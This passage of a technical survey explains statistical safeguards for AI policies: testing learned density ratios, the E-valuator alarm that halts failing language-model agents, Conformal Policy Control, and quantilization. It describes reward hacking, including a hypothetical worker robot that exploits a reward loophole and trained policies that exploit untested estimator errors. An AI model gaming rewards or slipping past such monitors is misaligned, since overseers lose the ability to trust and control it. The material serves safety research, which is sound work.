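Physicists also test the whole analysis on simulated data with a known answer. Maier and Spannowsky explain that an error too small to notice in one collision can add up over a dataset, so that an error of 0.01 nats in the same direction for each of 1,000 collisions comes to 10 nats. They make small changes to a trained network's weights and keep a change only if it brings fits to mock datasets closer to the known answer. In a simulated measurement of a property of the Higgs boson, this improved all 18 networks they tried.

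A policy designer can create a known shift using only reference data. The designer first splits the reference episodes randomly into two halves. The true ratio between the halves is 1 everywhere, so large estimated ratios indicate memorisation. The designer then chooses a region that holds 1% of the points and deletes 999 of every 1,000 points there from one half. The true ratio of the full half to the thinned half is then 990 in that region and 0.99 elsewhere. With 40,000 points per half, the full half has about 400 points in the region and the thinned half probably has none. If the discriminator gives a ratio of 50 there, its usual training settings understate a ratio of this kind by a factor of about 20.

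This is the most informative of these tests for a safety constraint, because it directly measures the error at large ratios. But it covers only the shifts that the designer planted, and policy training may exploit a kind of underestimate that nobody tested for.

### An alarm that tolerates a wrong ratio

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use a learned ratio in a way that doesn't require it to be accurate. The task is to stop language-model agents early if their answers are going to be wrong. A second model, the verifier, gives a score $S_t$ to each step, and E-valuator calculates

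$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\ldots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\ldots,S_t)}$$

where $p_1$ is the distribution of scores in runs that succeed and $p_0$ the distribution in runs that fail. It stops a run when $M_t$ passes a threshold. A false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded.

If the ratio were exact, the threshold could be set without data. $M_t$ would average 1 over successful runs at every step, and Ville's inequality would guarantee that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold would be 10. But if the learned ratio is three times too high, a run triggers the alarm once its true ratio reaches about 3.3, and up to 30% of successful runs could trigger a false alarm. In the experiments, a variant of this rule with learned ratios exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on four of six datasets.

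E-valuator learns the ratio from half of the labelled runs and uses the other half to set the threshold. It records the highest $M_t$ reached in each successful run in the second half, then picks the threshold from these maxima by rank. With 59 successful runs, for instance, the threshold can be the highest of the 59 values. If a threshold is low enough for more than 5% of successful runs to exceed it, the chance that 59 runs all stay below it is less than $0.95^{59}$, which is just under 5%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

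This argument does not depend on how E-valuator calculated $M_t$, so it holds even if the ratio is badly wrong. The cost bound in COptiDICE, by contrast, assumes the estimated ratio is correct. Benevedes and Thaler describe a similar safeguard in physics, where simulating many datasets shows how a learned statistic behaves. The network's quality then affects the width of the confidence intervals but not their validity.

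For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the method needs at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\alpha)$ successful runs. At 95% confidence, a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 runs.

The ratio still determines how many failing runs the alarm catches. When the permitted false-alarm rate was 40%, E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones on a set of multi-step questions. Applying the same threshold rule to the verifier's raw scores stopped 36% of failing runs.

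There is no guarantee about missed detections, which are the more serious error in most safety applications. A constant estimator, for example, would never raise an alarm, so it would produce no false alarms but miss every failure. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that users can swap the two groups to control the missed-detection rate instead, but this requires a sample of the failures to be caught, which nobody has for unforeseen harm. The calibration runs must also come from the same distribution as later successful runs, so changing the agent or its tasks can invalidate the threshold.

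A designer could use this method to check a trained policy by calibrating the alarm on fresh reference episodes. Suppose at most 5% of reference episodes trigger the alarm but 30% of the trained policy's episodes do. Then, apart from sampling error, the trained policy produces such episodes at least six times as often as the reference policy, no matter how poor the discriminator is. If the alarm doesn't trigger, the trained policy may still be far from the reference policy.

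### Clipping a new policy to a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the action ratio directly, using probabilities that both policies can report. Given a context $x$, such as a user's question, the deployed policy chooses actions with probability

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\left(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\right)$$

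A small $\beta$ gives almost the reference policy, and a large one gives almost the trained policy. The final ratio can exceed $\beta$, because the clipped probabilities must be scaled up to add to one. Suppose the trained policy takes an action 90% of the time and the reference policy takes it 10% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, clipping leaves 0.2 for that action and 0.1 for everything else. After rescaling, the policy takes the action 67% of the time, 6.7 times as often as the reference policy does.

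An earlier method that filtered actions by this ratio left the threshold for the user to tune. Prinster and colleagues instead let the user choose a permitted average harm $\alpha$ and find $\beta$ from recorded data. They start with a small $\beta$, raise it in steps, and stop before the estimated harm passes $\alpha$. The estimate weights the recorded harms by the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to those of the policies that produced the data. As a safety margin, it also includes one imaginary future case with the worst possible harm $B$ and the largest weight. They prove that

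$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in $\beta$ when one calibration record replaces another. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.24. This covers the fact that the same data both choose $\beta$ and judge it, which would otherwise favour policies whose harm the estimate understates.

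The theorem assumes that the reference policy's true average harm is at most $\alpha$ and that harm has an upper limit. Each policy must give positive probability to every action the others might take, and the distribution of contexts must not change. The theorem also uses exact weights, which take too long to compute when data come from several rounds, so the practical version approximates them. The guarantee holds only on average over contexts and calibration samples, so harm can be much more common in some contexts.

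Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic version of biological sequence design, where some sequences are infeasible. Without the limit, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon became infeasible. The method controlled that share, and at permitted levels above 60% it slightly improved the search, probably by wasting fewer trials. Rare, serious harm would require far lower levels. If the weights average 1 and the largest is 10, a limit of 0.001 needs about 10,000 calibration records just to offset the imaginary worst case, even if none of the records contains harm.

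The method suits a chatbot, because a program can generate a response, compare its probability under the two models and discard it before anyone reads it. It suits a robot less well, because a limit on each action only weakly controls the occupancy ratio. Prinster and colleagues suggest density-ratio estimation for cases where the probabilities can't be calculated, but estimation would bring back the errors that exact probabilities avoid.

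### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which caps the ratio without calculating it. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the reference policy takes them. Each action in that fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee that the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's, for any cost function.

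Suppose the reference policy causes harm in 1 of 100,000 episodes and the designer applies $q = 0.01$ to whole episodes. In the worst case, every harmful episode scores in the top 1%, and the quantilizer causes harm in 1 of 1,000 episodes. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 100,000.

A simple approximation is to generate 100 episodes from the reference policy in a simulator and carry out the one with the highest score. This method's harm rate has the same limit, because the chosen episode can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is.

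The drawback is that the policy can only do things the reference policy already does reasonably often. The values in the table are for reference-policy scores that are assumed to follow a normal distribution.

| Fraction $q$ | Highest ratio | Harm rate at most | Average score, in standard deviations above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 |
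| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 3.4 |

Each tenfold reduction in $q$ permits ten times as much harm but raises the score by less than the previous reduction did. No policy with the same cap on its ratio can score higher than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring episodes the largest ratio the cap allows.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three games with flawed rewards by training networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. In all three games, these quantilizers did better on the true reward than programs that maximised the flawed one. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did substantially better in Hopper, at $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied in only one of the three games, a pinball game where the quantilizers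 did somewhat worse. The guarantee covers exact sampling from the best fraction, which an imitating network only approximates.

The worker robot example from the section on reward hacking shows how much depends on $q$. The robot's reference policy exploits the loophole in 1% of episodes, and those episodes have the highest proxy reward. With $q = 0.5$, the robot exploits the loophole 2% of the time and does good work otherwise, so its true reward rises from −0.05 to 0.88. With $q = 0.01$, it always exploits the loophole, and its true reward is −5. The proxy reward keeps rising as $q$ falls to 0.01. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this danger as turning a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

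The cap weakens quickly if it applies to each action instead of the whole episode, because action ratios multiply across steps. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if the unwritten part of the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as bad. The reference policy's large benefits could then offset its large harms on average, while the best-scoring fraction contains only the harms.

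Finally, the designer has to know how often the reference policy causes harm. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the limit at $q = 0.01$ is 1 in 10. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the designer needs about 300,000 reference episodes with no harmful ones.
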